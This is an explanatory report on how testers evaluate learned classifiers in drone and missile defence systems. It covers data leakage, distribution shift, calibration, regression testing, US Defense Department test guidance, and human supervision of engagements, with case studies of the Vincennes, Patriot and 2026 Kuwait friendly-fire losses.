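Testers can measure a learned classifier's detection and false-alarm rates as they would any other classifier's. It is harder to know whether those rates will hold outside the test.

To train a drone classifier, engineers collect thousands of images that people have labelled "drone" or "not a drone". A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match most of the labels. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that an image-recognition program may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning. The Department considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many such components, but regards older, rule-based AI as "just software".

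Training a model can break four assumptions behind ordinary testing. The first two are that testers can tell from the specification which cases matter, and that nearly identical inputs produce the same output. The other two are that the test differs from what the developer has already used, and that a passed test still counts if nobody has changed the relevant code.

### Covering the operating envelope

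Testers divide a learned classifier's operating envelope into combinations of conditions and measure the error rate in each, because the classifier has no written limits to probe, whereas Phalanx has a preset band of speeds.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested programs that find drones in thermal-infrared video. They trained one on 120 video sequences from a public collection and tested it on 60 others from the same collection. Counting every frame separately, it missed 54 per cent of the drones, but the rate depended heavily on the background:

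| Background | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water | 12% |
| Sky | 22% |
| Mountains | 51% |
| Jungle | 58% |
| Buildings | 64% |
| Urban areas | 68% |

A manufacturer who tested this program only over water could truthfully say that it found 88 per cent of drones, although it would find only 32 per cent in a city. Adding more training images of difficult scenes might not help much, since 43 per cent of the training frames already showed buildings. The program also missed 65 per cent of drones that were about as warm as their surroundings, compared with 38 per cent of the rest.

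These rates are not the chance of missing a drone altogether, because the camera took 25 frames a second and one detection may be enough to raise an alarm. But a drone that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the extra frames help less than independent trials would.

As with live intercept tests, testers can rarely cover every combination of conditions, so they must focus on the conditions that matter most. For radar images, the results in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) suggest prioritising the scene and the viewing angle. Changes in the radar's frequency band or polarisation (the orientation of its waves) did less harm, and existing methods handled them well.

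Testers also have to decide how finely to divide each condition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), classifiers identified ground vehicles correctly 83 to 89 per cent of the time at the angles used in training. When researchers trained them at one angle and tested them at another 15 degrees away, average accuracy fell to 58 per cent. Training at both 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3 per cent at 45 degrees, hardly better than the 71.0 per cent from training at 30 degrees alone with the same amount of data. An engineer therefore cannot estimate a learned classifier's accuracy at one angle by interpolating between two others.

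Even testing every combination of conditions can miss differences in performance within a single category. In the mountain scenes, the infrared program did better when the drone was in front of open sky than in front of a forested slope. Testers who had recorded only "mountains" would not have seen this difference.

### Keeping training data out of the test

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. If they choose that part at random, the test can be far too easy. Suppose a receiver records a drone's radio signals for several minutes and developers cut the recording into hundreds of short segments. A random split puts some segments in training and others in the test, but all share the same drone, location and background interference. The classifier can then score well by recognising the recording rather than the type of drone, a problem researchers call data leakage.

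Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured how the split between training and test data changes the score of a classifier that tells two models of drone apart from public radio recordings. When Shulman divided segments of the recordings at random, the classifier scored 0.74 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. When he held out whole recordings for testing, it scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. The collection has only four recordings of each model, so the result does not show how well a classifier trained on many more would do. The margin of error he gives for the lower score, 0.44 to 0.47, is also too narrow, because he calculated it from individual segments, which are not independent.

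When a collection is small, a classifier can more easily get the labels right by recognising the recordings instead of the drones. Suppose some background features identify each recording but carry no information about the type of drone. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, can still label every recording correctly if there are no more recordings than features. With 19 such features, it can always do this for 19 recordings and has an even chance of doing it for 38. Shulman also ran a simulation in which no classifier could correctly label more than about 65 per cent of segments from new recordings. A more flexible classifier scored 99.5 per cent when he divided the segments at random between training and test sets, but 52 per cent on new recordings.

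Leakage sometimes has a smaller effect. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone detection by sound, kept each recording session entirely in either the training data or the test data. This lowered one classifier's detection rate from 94 to 88 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

Developers can divide the data by whatever will differ in the field, such as the site, season or sensor. With data from ten sites, they can train ten classifiers, each on nine sites, and test each one on the site left out. This estimates performance at a new site much better than a random division does, but each site counts as only one trial. If the classifiers meet their target at all ten sites, the result shows only that they would meet it at 74 per cent or more of similar sites, at 95 per cent confidence. More images from the same ten sites would not change that figure. If all ten are European airfields,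 the test also provides no evidence about deserts or harbours.

A test on one winter's data has a similar weakness, since the next winter may bring more snow or different birds.

### How much performance drops in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Two experiments from 2026 measured its effect on drone detection.

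Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, trained a program to detect drones by sound. Most of their data came from their own microphones, which had recorded 71 hours of drones and 380 hours of background noise. They kept eight recording sessions for testing and set the alarm threshold so that the program raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of one-second clips from those sessions. Without changing the threshold, they then played it five collections of drone sounds recorded at other sites with other microphones:

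| Training method | Detected, familiar equipment | Detected, new sites and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Drone and background recordings only | 86% | 70% |
| Earlier training on general sounds added | 92% | 78% |
| Artificially altered recordings also added | 92% | 83% |

The altered recordings imitated other microphones, noisier surroundings and different rotor speeds. They raised the detection rate by about four percentage points in new conditions but made almost no difference on familiar equipment, so testing only on familiar equipment would have missed their benefit.

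Detection rates differed widely between the five collections, which the averages do not show. Every version of the program detected more than 98 per cent of drones in two collections. In the hardest collection, the simplest version detected 17 per cent and the best detected 66 per cent.

Reuter and colleagues also tested the program on recordings of traffic and everyday sounds, and report that it produced equally few false alarms. However, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for a microphone that runs all day. If each second counted separately, that rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour at a site with no drones.

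The second experiment tested the effect of changing the camera. Lenhard and colleagues used a collection in which two infrared cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec, had filmed the same flights. They trained one detector on each camera's video of a harbour, then tested both detectors on each camera's video of a university campus. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of drones found with the share of reports that were correct:

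| Training camera | Tested on FLIR video | Tested on InfraTec video |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |

The detector trained on FLIR video did much worse on InfraTec video than the detector trained on InfraTec video. On FLIR video, the two detectors did almost equally well, so a tester who used only that video might have concluded that changing cameras was harmless. The cameras also had different positions and fields of view, which may explain part of the drop on InfraTec video.

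Larger changes in the test data had larger effects. A detector trained mostly on video shot from the ground missed 99.9 per cent of drones in video shot from another drone. That video also showed heat in artificial colours. But unfamiliar data did not always lower the score. The same detector scored 0.732 on the campus video, while a detector trained on harbour video from the same two cameras scored 0.685. The first detector's training data was larger and more varied, which may have more than made up for the lack of video from those cameras.

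Neither experiment involved a military system or an enemy trying to avoid detection. The size of the drop would differ for another sensor or program, so a buyer needs a measurement from the system on offer.

### Small changes to the input

A learned component may change its output when the input changes in ways that a person would barely notice. In one infrared video, a detector lost a drone when the camera appeared to adjust its contrast automatically, although the drone stayed visible. In another, it reported letters from the camera's on-screen text as drones.

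In a robustness test, engineers alter recorded inputs by controlled amounts, for example by adding noise, blurring the image or changing its brightness. They record how often the classifier's answer changes and how large an alteration is needed to change it. The test can show that the classifier becomes unreliable in light fog before anyone has filmed drones in fog.

Tests that use random alterations can miss the most damaging ones. If one small alteration in 10,000 makes a classifier fail, a test of 1,000 random alterations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but an enemy who searched systematically might find one. Test teams therefore also employ people to look for failures deliberately.

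Mathematical proof can sometimes cover every alteration to an image within a stated limit, such as any change of up to 1 per cent in the brightness of any pixel. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the Pentagon's AI guidebook, say that such formal methods can rule out some kinds of problem early and make some tests unnecessary. But a proof covers only alterations that can be defined exactly, and no formula describes everything that weather or a new paint scheme does to an image. For certification, Jordan and Sparrow ask whether testers can describe a learned component's sensitivity to small changes and its worst-case performance well enough.

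### Calibration of confidence scores

Many classifiers give each object a confidence score, such as "90 per cent likely to be a drone". The scores are calibrated if they match the facts, so that about 90 of every 100 objects with that score really are drones. To check this, testers sort objects into groups by score and count the drones in each group. In this invented example, every score is too high:

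| Average score | Objects | Drones | Actual share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 25 | 5% | 5 |
| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 15 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 |

Weighting each gap by the group's share of the objects gives the expected calibration error:

0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 9 percentage points.

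The error is largest in the top group, where it matters most. A crew that fired at all 100 objects in that group would expect about 10 to be harmless, but 30 would be. Engineers can correct the scores with a simple conversion, so that the system displays 70 per cent when the classifier produces 90. They should check the conversion on new data, because finding 70 drones in a group of 100 is compatible with a true share from 60 to 79 per cent.

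The corrected scores stay accurate only while the mix of objects stays the same. Suppose drones become ten times rarer but look the same as before, and the number of harmless objects does not change. The top group now contains 7 drones and 30 harmless objects, so the share of drones is

7 / (7 + 30) ≈ 19 per cent,

although the system still displays 70. An engineer who knew the new base rate could recalculate the scores, but a defender seldom knows how many drones the enemy will send. If the enemy's drones also look different from those in the test, even the right base rate would not fix the scores.

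### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on drones and birds will label any object as one or the other, even a party balloon, and may give that label a high score. The early-warning computer at Thule made a similar mistake when it reported the rising moon as a missile attack.

One remedy is to add a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data. The classifier converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its features. The check measures how far a new image's list is from those of the training images, and flags the object if the distance exceeds a set limit. The system can then warn the operator or withhold a label.

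As with any alarm threshold, lowering the distance limit catches more strange objects but causes more needless warnings about familiar ones. A strange object may also produce features that happen to resemble a drone's, and the check then fails because the distance is small.

A check meant to recognise unfamiliar objects has to be tested on unfamiliar objects, preferably some stranger than others. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes such a set for a radar classifier trained on simulated images of ten types of target. The set includes real images of the same types, images of two of the types taken from a higher angle, and two collections of very different material. A good result on this set would still not show that the check could recognise every unfamiliar object, because in war the enemy, rather than the tester, chooses the objects.

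Flagging an object also does not determine how to respond to it. An unfamiliar object heading for a ship may be a new kind of missile, and the crew may have only seconds to decide.

### Re-testing after an update

Engineers who fix one line of an ordinary program can often work out which functions the change affects. Retraining a classifier may change every parameter, so it can improve performance in one condition and cause new errors in another. Training also involves chance, so a second run on the same data can produce a different classifier. Reuter and colleagues therefore trained each version of their program ten times.

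Testers respond with regression tests, in which they run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and compare the answers one by one. An invented test with 10,000 cases might give this result:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

A new version of a model might raise accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent but get 200 cases wrong that the old one got right. The totals alone don't show what kind of cases these are. If they are scattered, the update is probably worth having, but if 150 of them involve low-flying drones at dusk, the update has introduced a weakness that an enemy could use.

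A regression test becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 classifiers that are all 90 per cent accurate and make independent errors, then test each on 100 cases. The best will score about 95 per cent on average, purely by luck. Testers can avoid this by keeping a second set of cases secret and adding new ones regularly.

When a classifier is updated, earlier live trials lose some of their value as evidence, and regression tests cannot restore it. If an interceptor hit ten targets with the old classifier, those hits are still good evidence about its motor and steering, but they may be weak evidence about whether the new classifier would have chosen the same targets. Testers have to work out which parts of the old evidence the update affects.

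### Monitoring in use

No test covers every condition, so operators also need to watch for signs that the inputs have changed. Monitoring software can compare recent inputs with the test data, for example by average brightness, number of objects per hour or distribution of confidence scores. If a classifier flagged 2 per cent of objects during testing but flags 6 per cent in service, engineers should investigate.

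A system's accuracy is hard to measure in the field because nobody knows for certain which objects were drones. A rise in alarms may mean that the classifier has started to misclassify migrating birds as drones, or that more drones are coming. A drone that the system misses may leave no record. Operators can partly solve this problem by flying their own drones past the system at random times and counting how many it misses.

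Jordan and Sparrow point out that the extra instruments needed for monitoring take up space, add weight and use power, although they also produce valuable information.

Runtime assurance uses a simpler program to check the learned one while it operates. For example, the simpler program might block any engagement inside an airliner's flight path, regardless of the classifier's output. Testers can examine this rule by ordinary methods, but it works only if the flight-path data are correct. The rule can prevent some wrongful engagements but does not help when the classifier misses a threat.

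### What US guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main rules for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that contain AI. It names missile defence as an example. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not yet mature.

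The Department of Defense requires a plan for four sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | No |

The independent set must represent real operations and contain both familiar and new kinds of example, and it should grow over time. It must also have no case in common with the other three sets. This prevents the most obvious form of leakage, but two segments of one recording are different cases, so developers could comply and still have nearly identical data in the independent set and another set. The manual also tells testers to define criteria for an adequate test. Suggested measures include how much the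 test data differ from the training data and how well they match the place of use.

Testers must also examine the model inside the complete system. They must consider whether compressing it to fit a smaller computer changes its behaviour, and whether an enemy could deceive it or corrupt its training data. Their plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model and which tests follow each retraining.

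These duties continue after the system enters service. The programme manager must set criteria for new operational tests, and testers must support timely detection of changes in the data. They must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

In its manual, the Department of Defense sets no minimum number of trials, no required variety of sites and no limit on how far performance may drop in new conditions. It lists accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the detection rate) as example measures, but does not mention the calibration of scores. It leaves these choices to each programme, which is understandable because a drone detector and a missile-defence radar need different limits. But this makes "tested in accordance with the manual" a weak claim unless the programme publishes its choices.

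The Department of Defense's two developmental-test guidebooks are advisory. The one on AI, published in February 2025, urges programmes to involve testers from the start of development, because engineers revise learned models continually. It also recommends that testers help write testable requirements. The guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, recommends continuous testing, including after the department has accepted a system, and automated searches for the boundaries at which behaviour changes. It excludes automatic systems without complex rules, so it might not cover an older close-in gun.

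The Pentagon does not appear to have revised or withdrawn the manual in the first half of 2026. The Department of War's (the Department of Defense's new name) *DoW Manuals & Publications* has entries up to 10 July 2026 and still lists the manual with its original date and no later change. The AI guidebook also appears unchanged. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, records the guidebook's publication but no later revision. The log does not include the autonomy guidebook, so it cannot show whether that guidebook has been revised or withdrawn.

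Part of the AI guidebook is out of date. Jordan and Sparrow explained its chapter on requirements using the mandatory categories of JCIDS, the Pentagon's process for setting military requirements. According to DAU, the Pentagon replaced that process in January 2026. Jordan and Sparrow also said a second edition would cover generative AI and reinforcement learning.

### Whether learned systems are easier to test

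In one respect, testers can examine a learned classifier far more thoroughly than an interceptor, because they can replay recorded sensor data through any number of classifiers with little effort. Lenhard and colleagues compared seven detectors on the same 70,214 frames without flying a drone. Testers can also repeat a failure exactly, change one detail and see whether the failure disappears.

Engineers can replay recorded data through rule-based software too, so this advantage depends on having recordings rather than on using machine learning. Developers of learned systems do tend to have more recorded data, since they need it for training.

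Counting frames also overstates the evidence, because the 70,214 frames came from 60 video sequences and frames from one sequence closely resemble each other. If a detector had found the drone in all 60 sequences, and the sequences were independent, the result would support a detection rate of at least about 0.95 at 95 per cent confidence. Treating every frame as a separate successful trial would raise that lower bound above 0.9999.

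Replay can miss faults that depend on the rest of the system. A recording contains only what the sensor collected at the time, but a new classifier might have pointed the sensor elsewhere. Testers who replay short recordings on a freshly started computer would not find a fault like the clock error at Dhahran, which grew over many hours.

Simulation can supply situations that nobody has recorded, and Jordan and Sparrow note that it can replace some open-air tests and help testers plan the others. It is especially attractive for missiles because real flights are rare. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, divides data from simulated flights of a manoeuvring missile into a training set and a test set. Because both sets come from the same simulation, the test shows how well the program predicts other simulated flights, although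 the paper describes the test set as a realistic measure of how the program will handle new data. If the simulated missile turns more gently than a real one, the program can learn that error and still pass the test.

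## Testing autonomous response together with its human supervisors

When a soldier watches a classifier's output and can approve or stop a shot, a reliability claim has to cover the soldier and the equipment together. A success rate for the equipment alone describes only part of the system. Testers can replay a recording through the classifier ten thousand times, but they can't repeat a test that often with the soldier, who gets tired and remembers the last run.

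With a person in the loop (approval), the weapon fires only on that person's order. With a person on the loop (veto), it fires unless that person stops it. With people out of the loop (full autonomy), nobody reviews individual engagements, and people influence the outcome only beforehand, by choosing the settings and where and when to switch the system on.

Approval and veto differ most when the person is too slow, because a weapon that needs approval lets the threat through, while one that fires unless vetoed has already fired.

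### When a veto is real

A veto is worth something only if there is time to use it. The invented budget below compares a supersonic missile that skims the sea, which the Earth's curve hides from a ship's radar until it is about 30 kilometres away, with a slow propeller drone:

| | Fast missile | Slow drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 800 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Distance at detection | 30 km | 10 km |
| Closest acceptable interception | 5 km | 1 km |
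| Time until it gets that close | 31 s | 180 s |
| Tracking and classification | 6 s | 20 s |
| Launch and flight of the interceptor | 7 s | 3 s |
| Time left for a person | 18 s | 157 s |

Operators with 18 seconds to respond to an alarm can press a button in time, but they can barely check anything first. Suppose they need 15 seconds on average to notice the alarm, compare it with a second source and act, with a standard deviation of 4.5 seconds. If their times follow a bell curve, they miss the deadline about one time in four. Testers therefore need to measure the whole spread of reaction times, not just the average, which is three seconds under the deadline.

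A person who uses all 18 seconds also gives up any second attempt. Assume that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and that the defence needs two seconds to launch and two more to judge whether a shot worked. If the person takes h seconds, the first interceptor meets the missile about 21.1 + 0.56h seconds after detection. The second has to leave by 26.25 seconds, so

21.1 + 0.56h + 4 ≤ 26.25, which gives h ≤ 2.

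Two seconds is too short for a considered decision, so the crew has to choose between thinking and keeping a second shot in reserve.

An operator has plenty of time to review the drone if it arrives alone. If 50 arrive together and one operator reviews them in turn, the 157 seconds allow about three seconds for each. The operator could approve the whole group at once, but a single mistake would then apply to all 50 objects.

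The earlier example of 10 hostile objects among 10,000 tracks shows what lateness costs. The classifier raised about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones. Give it a supervisor with perfect judgement who is late one time in four:

| Arrangement | Hostile objects engaged, out of 10 | Harmless objects engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 7.4 | 0 |
| Veto | 9.9 | 25 |
| Full autonomy | 9.9 | 99.9 |

If a test included only hostile targets, human veto and full autonomy would score the same, and human approval would score lowest. Most intercept tests include only hostile targets, so they can make it look as though removing the person has no drawbacks.

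### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval air defence system, and was exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats at the time.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. A test of the radar would have given the same result.

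The errors arose between the equipment and the people who used it:

1. **The transponder code.** An operator aimed the ship's identification equipment at the airfield and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The aiming point did not follow the aircraft automatically, and someone had to move it by hand. The code probably came from an F-14 on the ground, according to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy historian's account.
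2. **The timetable.** A sailor looked for a scheduled flight and found none. The room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.
3. **The track number.** The airliner first appeared as track 4474. The computer then matched it with a track from another American ship, USS *Sides*, renumbered it 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. They were right about the jet, but the airliner was climbing, and Cox gives its speed as 360 knots.

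Crowe called the altitude mistake the most puzzling, and investigators could not reconcile the crew's reports with the recorded data. Cox's account of the track numbers explains at least one of those reports. It also means that "the crew misread the data" is too simple an explanation, because a system that reuses a track number within minutes makes this mistake more likely.

Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, far longer than the time budget for a missile given above. Time pressure still mattered, since the order to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But Commander David Carlson of the *Sides*, a frigate without Aegis, watched the same aircraft and concluded it was an airliner. It was climbing steadily, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis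 ship had better information.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the mistaken readings had led Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat. Crowe argued that they had probably not decided the outcome, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the incident weakens a reliability claim even more, because a crew with perfect readings would also have fired. The fault would then lie in the rule for unidentified aircraft, which is as much a part of the system as the radar.

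A test could have separated the two explanations without live weapons. Testers would put complete crews in a mock-up of the control room and simulate a surface battle, a late airliner from a shared airfield and a reused track number. Half the crews would hear correct altitude reports and half wrong ones, and testers would count how many in each group decided to fire. Crowe watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island after the disaster. Under the zero-failure rule, all 29 crews in a test would have to hold fire to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of crews would do so.

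Crowe recommended redesigning the displays and suggested studying a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon also planned psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The display change addresses the fatal confusion much more directly, because even a calm operator can ask about the wrong track number.

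Another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, made a similar mistake 36 years later. On 21 December 2024, it shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigators considered the loss entirely avoidable and blamed a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Testing with a fully trained crew and working equipment would show little about how a ship in that condition would perform. To reproduce the conditions, testers would have had to switch off the equipment that was failing at sea and run the trial while the carrier's own jets were returning.

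### Patriot's shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot missile system destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

In the first case, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado's transponder gave no usable reply, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight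 path changed if the crew had waited.

The unit shot down the F-18 because of the false missile track that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. By most accounts the unit was in automatic mode, and an order to make the launchers ready was enough for it to fire. So a person took part in both decisions, but the officer who gave that order may not have thought of it as an order to shoot.

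The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. It credited Patriot with substantial success against missiles and identified three shortcomings. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Patriot units had too little information about what other forces were doing in the air around them. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

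The board's figures show how badly the setting suited the war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It made 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. That is only about one wrongful engagement per 20,000 sorties, but this rate understates the risk because many of those aircraft never came within Patriot's range.

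Different tests would have exposed the different faults. For the Tornado, testers could have flown friendly aircraft with non-working transponders down the approach to an airfield, past a battery cut off from its headquarters. They would have logged every object the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile and every one the crew would have shot. For the F-18, testers needed to switch on as many radars and jammers as the Army planned to use together and watch an empty sky for false tracks. The identification fault required no new test, because the board noted that it had already appeared in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

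Crews also had good reason to fear holding fire, after the Scud that Patriot failed to engage at Dhahran in 1991.

### The losses over Kuwait in March 2026

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests ground-launched missiles.

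The weapon was probably something else. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people familiar with the incident, who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer favoured the ground-fire theory. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, notes a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 shot down all three F-15s, but calls it uncorroborated. He also reports that three Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

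The cause remains officially unexplained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire and gives no reason. The losses therefore cannot be counted as a failure of automated air defence. If the reports about the fighter are right, the losses are a warning about human approval. A pilot acting on a single mistaken belief could shoot three times, so the three shots would be a common-cause failure rather than three separate errors of judgement.

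Which test would have helped depends on what went wrong. The former pilot said the normal procedure is to send a radio challenge and, if no friendly code comes back, to check the aircraft by sight. He added that silence alone does not justify an attack. It is not known whether the F-15s had their transponders on. If the two air forces had loaded incompatible codes, a ground check before take-off would have found the problem. If the pilot skipped the visual check under pressure, only an exercise in which unannounced allied aircraft fly into a simulated raid could have revealed that weakness.

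### Experiments on reliance

Both the Patriot crews and Carlson trusted equipment too much, though in Carlson's case the equipment was someone else's. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, and too little trust algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied when people reject AI advice and when they rely on it too readily, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' answers also depended on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.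 A good published test record may therefore make crews less likely to notice a system's next error.

The participants were members of the public, so the study does not show how often a trained crew would defer. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could be the wrong amount of training.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used advice that was worthless by design. People judged from briefly displayed images whether targets in a simulated drone operation were enemies, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decisions 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and gives way in 60 per cent of random disagreements would be right in only

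0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46 per cent

of those cases. Most real equipment gives much better advice than that, so deferring to it is often sensible. The experiment shows that people defer even when the advice contains no information.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, most of them unrelated to weapons. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Having a human check every shot is therefore not evidence that the check helps.

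Testers can measure it by inserting wrong advice into realistic shifts. They need two figures: how often crews follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that crews follow wrong advice less than 10 per cent of the time takes 29 inserted errors without a single crew following one. These should be rare, because a crew that meets an error every few minutes will become suspicious. At one per eight-hour shift, 29 errors take 29 shifts, which ten crews could complete in three days. (Three errors from one crew are not fully independent, so more crews would be better.)

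In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense says that its models and measures of "human-autonomy teaming" are not yet comprehensive or mature. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act. It may therefore not cover a program that only advises a person whether to shoot, although Holbrook's experiments concerned that kind of advice.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

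The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding where to switch a system on and what it may attack, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It leaves "appropriate" undefined, so two programmes could supervise their systems very differently and both comply.

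The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, and run realistic developmental and operational tests, to show that the system works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The system must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Significant changes require new testing. The directive doesn't set a minimum success rate, a maximum rate of wrongful engagements or a required number of trials.

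Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review but must still follow the testing rules. The exemption is for local defence, which includes the ordinary use of a gun like Phalanx but would be hard to apply to a system that defends a whole country.

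The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would write much of this policy into law. As drafted, however, it would exempt supervised defences against such attacks from both its special testing rules and review.

### The case for and against removing the person

Speed and saturation are the main arguments for full autonomy. Against the fast missile above, a person who wants to keep a second shot in reserve has two seconds to decide. An operator who carefully reviews each of 50 incoming drones may still be on the thirtieth when the first arrive. Supporters can add that people are poor safeguards, since human decisions led to the losses of Flight 655, the Tornado and the jet from the *Truman*.

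One argument against autonomous response is that automated systems can interact in ways that no test of a single system reveals. One battery may classify another's interceptor as an incoming missile and fire at it, and a third battery must then classify the new interceptor. Twenty batteries form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and testing each battery alone covers none of them. Shared software can also spread an error more widely than a confused crew, which endangers the aircraft near one ship, because a faulty update can make every battery misjudge the same type of airliner on the same day.

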